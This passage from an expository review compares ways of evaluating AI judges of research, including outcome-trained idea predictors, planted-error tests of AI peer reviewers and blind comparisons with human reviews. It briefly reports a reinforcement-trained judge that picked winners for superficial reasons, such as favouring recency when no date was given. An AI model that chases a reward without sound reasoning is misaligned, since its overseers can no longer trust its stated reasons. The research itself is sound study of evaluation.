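Training raised agreement by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 6, because the judge began agreeing with the panel in most of the cases where it had been right to disagree. A developer can't detect this drop in accuracy from the panel's labels and needs other evidence, such as later results, deliberately planted errors, or a blind comparison by people outside the panel.

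### Judges trained on results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They paired ideas that had been compared in the same conference paper and labelled the one that did better on most of the benchmarks as the winner. This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers.

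At least one idea in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. A prediction counted as right only if the model picked the winning idea whichever one it saw first. With the search tool, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% after. A model that guessed at random but chose the same idea in both orders would be right 50% of the time, so the tuned model had clearly learned something about the ideas.

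Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 27 in total (60.0%). The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is suggestive, but could plausibly be due to chance.

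There was hardly any expert consensus for the system to beat. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which the researchers compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average.

The researchers then checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas reduced it little. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions. To search more broadly, the researchers had a language model propose features that distinguished the ideas the system preferred from those it rejected, such as being more specialised. Across 289 such features, accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winner had more of the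 feature and 69% on pairs where it had less.

A judge that relied on only one of these features would get nearly everything wrong in the second group, so no single feature explains the result. A mixture of many weak cues could still explain it, and Wen and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They count 255 of the 289 features as harmless because accuracy on the second group stayed above 62%, which is a generous threshold for a system that averages 77%.

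A final test used unpublished ideas that researchers in an earlier study had carried out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked the same kind of question with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks, so each label shows which idea scored higher on one benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge chose correctly in both orders of presentation.

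| Judge | Held-out NLP pairs | Pairs from other fields | Test pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25 | 13 | 20 |
| Trained on results only | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| Trained to reason first, with reinforcement learning | 71 | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 61 | 46 | – |

The small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on familiar material. That lead disappeared on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, where all the judges scored below the 50% that a consistent guesser would get. Much of the small model's improvement over the untrained model on those pairs probably came from no longer changing its answer when the order of the pair changed. The result on the older test set is better evidence of transfer, although the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had scored 77% on a slightly smaller version of it.

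The judge that transferred best also gave some of the worst reasons. Mule and colleagues found that its explanations got shorter during training and often became superficial. For instance, it would prefer an idea for being more recent when neither description mentioned a date. The model was rewarded for picking the right winner, and it learned to do so without a sound argument.

Both studies use results rather than reviews as labels, so a judge can learn to be right where experts are wrong. If Wen and colleagues had used their experts' majority votes as labels, 23 of the 45 would have been wrong, and a model could not have learned from them which ideas work. When a question has a measurable answer, expert labels are a substitute for that answer, and sometimes a poor one.

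Results have drawbacks too. Researchers usually hope their own method will win, and they choose the benchmarks and tune the competing methods. A benchmark score also doesn't show whether an idea is important, safe or worth the cost. In medicine, a patient may recover despite bad advice.

Some outcomes are themselves expert verdicts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares AI reviews of finance papers with whether three leading journals published those papers within two years. Publication is a later event, but reviewers and editors decide it. Some peer-review judges predict the next year's conference scores, which also tests fidelity to expert judgment.

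### Planted errors

A researcher who inserts a mistake into a sound paper knows what a good reviewer should find. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Imitation* with 257 papers from five AI conferences. A language model first mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on one another. The researchers then created 1,164 test cases by inserting one contradiction into each copy of a paper, at different distances from the main claims. Another model, o3, judged whether each review identified the contradiction.

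All the systems they tested were prompted general models with no fine-tuning. Their own system did best. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to read each paper three times before reviewing it, and caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. Part of that lead came from the model, since replacing GPT with Claude in one of the older systems also helped considerably. Every system did worse on contradictions further from the main claims.

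The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it named the exact problem 16% of the time and raised a similar concern 26% of the time. The drop has several possible causes. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, some withdrawal notes were vague, and planted contradictions can be easier to spot. In a sample of 50 planted contradictions, human raters found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

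The same gap appears in a different task, turning questions into database queries. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the system withheld 70 to 90% of answers with planted errors because of checks by a language model, but the complete scoring system withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. Even the higher figures are inflated, because the system also withheld more than a third of the unaltered answers.

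In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or the general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. OpenReviewer-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews. The other models in the table are prompted. Each cell gives the percentage of errors found.

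| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 37 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61 | 81 |
| Skepthical (several models with tools) | 71 | 77 |

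The trained reviewer found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. But Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test the untuned Llama model, so we can't tell whether training on reviews made it worse. A model of that size might have found few errors anyway.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Fang and colleagues trained an equally small system to log and check a paper's claims, and it found about a quarter of a different set of planted errors. Conference reviews mostly discuss novelty, experiments and clarity, and seldom point out a wrong sign in an equation, so a model that imitates them will probably do the same.

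Detection rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each benchmark's builders decide how hard the planted errors are to find. One version of *FLAWS* (2025) kept only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had written, after filtering that was partly meant to remove easy ones. Some planted errors aren't errors at all. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 by hand and judged 33 valid, two not wrong and five ambiguous. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers see an original experiment design beside an altered one and choose the sounder design before learning what the flaw was. They then decide whether the flaw was fair and consequential. Experts still have a role in such tests, but they only have to confirm a particular error, which is easier than finding it.

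Omissions may be the hardest errors to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper.

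A judge can also find many errors by raising many false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. If a share π of items contain an error, and a judge flags a share D of the faulty items and F of the sound ones, then the share of its alarms that are real is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

Suppose a judge raises an alarm on 80% of faulty items (D) and 5% of sound ones (F). If half the items are faulty, as in many tests, 94% of its alarms are real. If only 1% are faulty, 14% of its alarms are real. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations used in radiotherapy and related fields, estimates that for seven of its models, at most 9% of alarms would be real if 1% of items were faulty.

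A judge could also notice an error but fail to weigh it properly when scoring the paper. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results for 11 models on 717 known issues in 200 papers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the issues but got only 42% exactly right, including how serious they were. A survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), describes tests that found no statistically significant difference between how much automated reviewers' scores moved after edits that undermined a paper's soundness and after superficial edits.

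### A blind comparison with paid experts

Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone can define and insert. A review also has to be useful, and one way to test this is to show a human review and an AI review of the same paper to someone who doesn't know which is which. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers from a Harvard service that gives academics comments on drafts before they submit them to a journal. The service chooses its reviewers carefully and pays them well. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

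Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For one, it received the manuscript and the instructions the human reviewers had followed. For the other, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web. King and Worthington call the condition with web search "tuned", but they tuned only the prompt and did not train the model on reviews in either condition.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, made most of the preference judgments, comparing the AI and human reviews of every paper overall and on each topic relevant to the paper. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'.

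Language models tend to favour text written by other language models, even those from another company. To test for this, the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. That controls for wording, but GPT-5.5 and Claude may also share ideas about what makes a good review, such as that it should cover as many topics as possible. The editors' judgements are valuable because they don't depend on those shared ideas, but the editors judged only some of the papers.

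A preference is still a form of agreement, here with GPT-5.5 and former editors instead of a panel of reviewers. The rate of incorrect claims comes closer to measuring correctness. King and Worthington didn't test whether authors who followed the AI's advice wrote better papers. The reviewers also didn't have to decide whether a paper was good enough to publish, so the result concerns skill at commenting more than at scoring.

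Other comparisons find a smaller gap between AI and human reviewers. In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, described in the survey on the arms race, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms. On a measure that required a criticism to be correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the top-rated human reviewer 48%. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), which runs an AI reviewing tool, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 49% of papers when whole reviews were compared. King and Worthington themselves cite a comparison on 119 medical articles in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. These studies used different models, different human reviewers and different people to judge the reviews.

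### Should a strong model learn from weaker reviewers?

If a model already reviews papers better than most reviewers, training it on their reviews could make it less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing a review, including its omissions. It penalizes a correct criticism that the reviewer didn't make, just as it penalizes a false one.

How much harm this does depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the judge can recognise a certain kind of flaw, and reviewers mention it with probability m when it is present. Training pushes the judge to report the flaw with probability m. If the developer then takes the judge's most likely verdict, the judge always reports the flaw when m is above one half and never reports it when m is below one half. The judge can therefore be more accurate than the reviewers if they miss a flaw only occasionally, but it will always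 miss a flaw that most of them miss.

For errors in scientific papers, m may well be below one half. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. If each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding a flaw, training on one review per paper teaches the judge to ignore it. Combining the criticisms of three independent reviewers would raise m to 1 − 0.75³ = 58%, enough to teach the judge to report the flaw instead. A majority vote of the same three would lower m to 16%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so combining their criticisms would help less, and it would also combine their false alarms.

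OpenReviewer-8B's poor results fit this argument, as does the experts' failure to predict results better than chance. Neither tests it directly, which would require training a strong model on reviews and measuring how many planted errors it finds before and after. ActReview provides evidence against the argument. When told what type of weakness to look for, its small model was technically correct about as often as a prompted GPT-5.1, even though it had learned from conference criticisms. Its training data also included authors' replies, which may have helped because authors have a strong reason to point out mistaken criticisms.

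Labels from mathematicians are a stronger counterexample. The validity of a proof is objective, and a mathematician who checks one carefully will usually be right, so the scores that trained the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 are probably much closer to the truth than a conference reviewer's rating. The argument against expert labels applies only to tasks on which experts are often wrong.

Defenders of expert labels can reply that experts supply standards that outcomes can't provide. A benchmark result shows which method scored higher, but not whether the benchmark was worth improving on. A patient's recovery doesn't show whether the explanation was kind or whether the physician should have mentioned a rare side effect. Even deciding that a deleted sentence is an error, as in Litvak's psychology papers, requires a view of what a paper should report.

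Some evidence suggests that models lack such standards. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares automated evaluators with 25,139 ratings of research ideas by scientists, and none of the evaluators performs well. Prompted judges tend to give every idea nearly the same middling score. But the study treats the scientists' ratings as the truth, so it shows that the evaluators disagree with experts on matters such as novelty, not that the experts are right. The results of Wen and colleagues give reason to doubt experts' judgments about whether an idea will work.

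Experts can also pass on their standards without labelling thousands of items. In one of King and Worthington's two conditions, Claude received only the reviewers' guidelines and the paper. In the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, detailed instructions raised Gemini's detection rate by 25 points on astrophysics and 40 on machine learning. These instructions contain much professional judgement about what to check, but none of the errors that a tired reviewer makes on a particular paper.

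Physicians may be unable to explain in instructions where a 3 becomes a 4, but a judge can learn this from their labels. Expert labels are a sensible training target when it is up to the experts to set the standard, such as how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. When the question is whether an answer contains a mistake, it may be more useful for experts to check the judge's specific claims than to write reviews for it to imitate. An expert who would have overlooked a wrong dose can usually confirm it once someone points it out, and the developer can then train the judge on the confirmed errors, including those the original reviewers missed.
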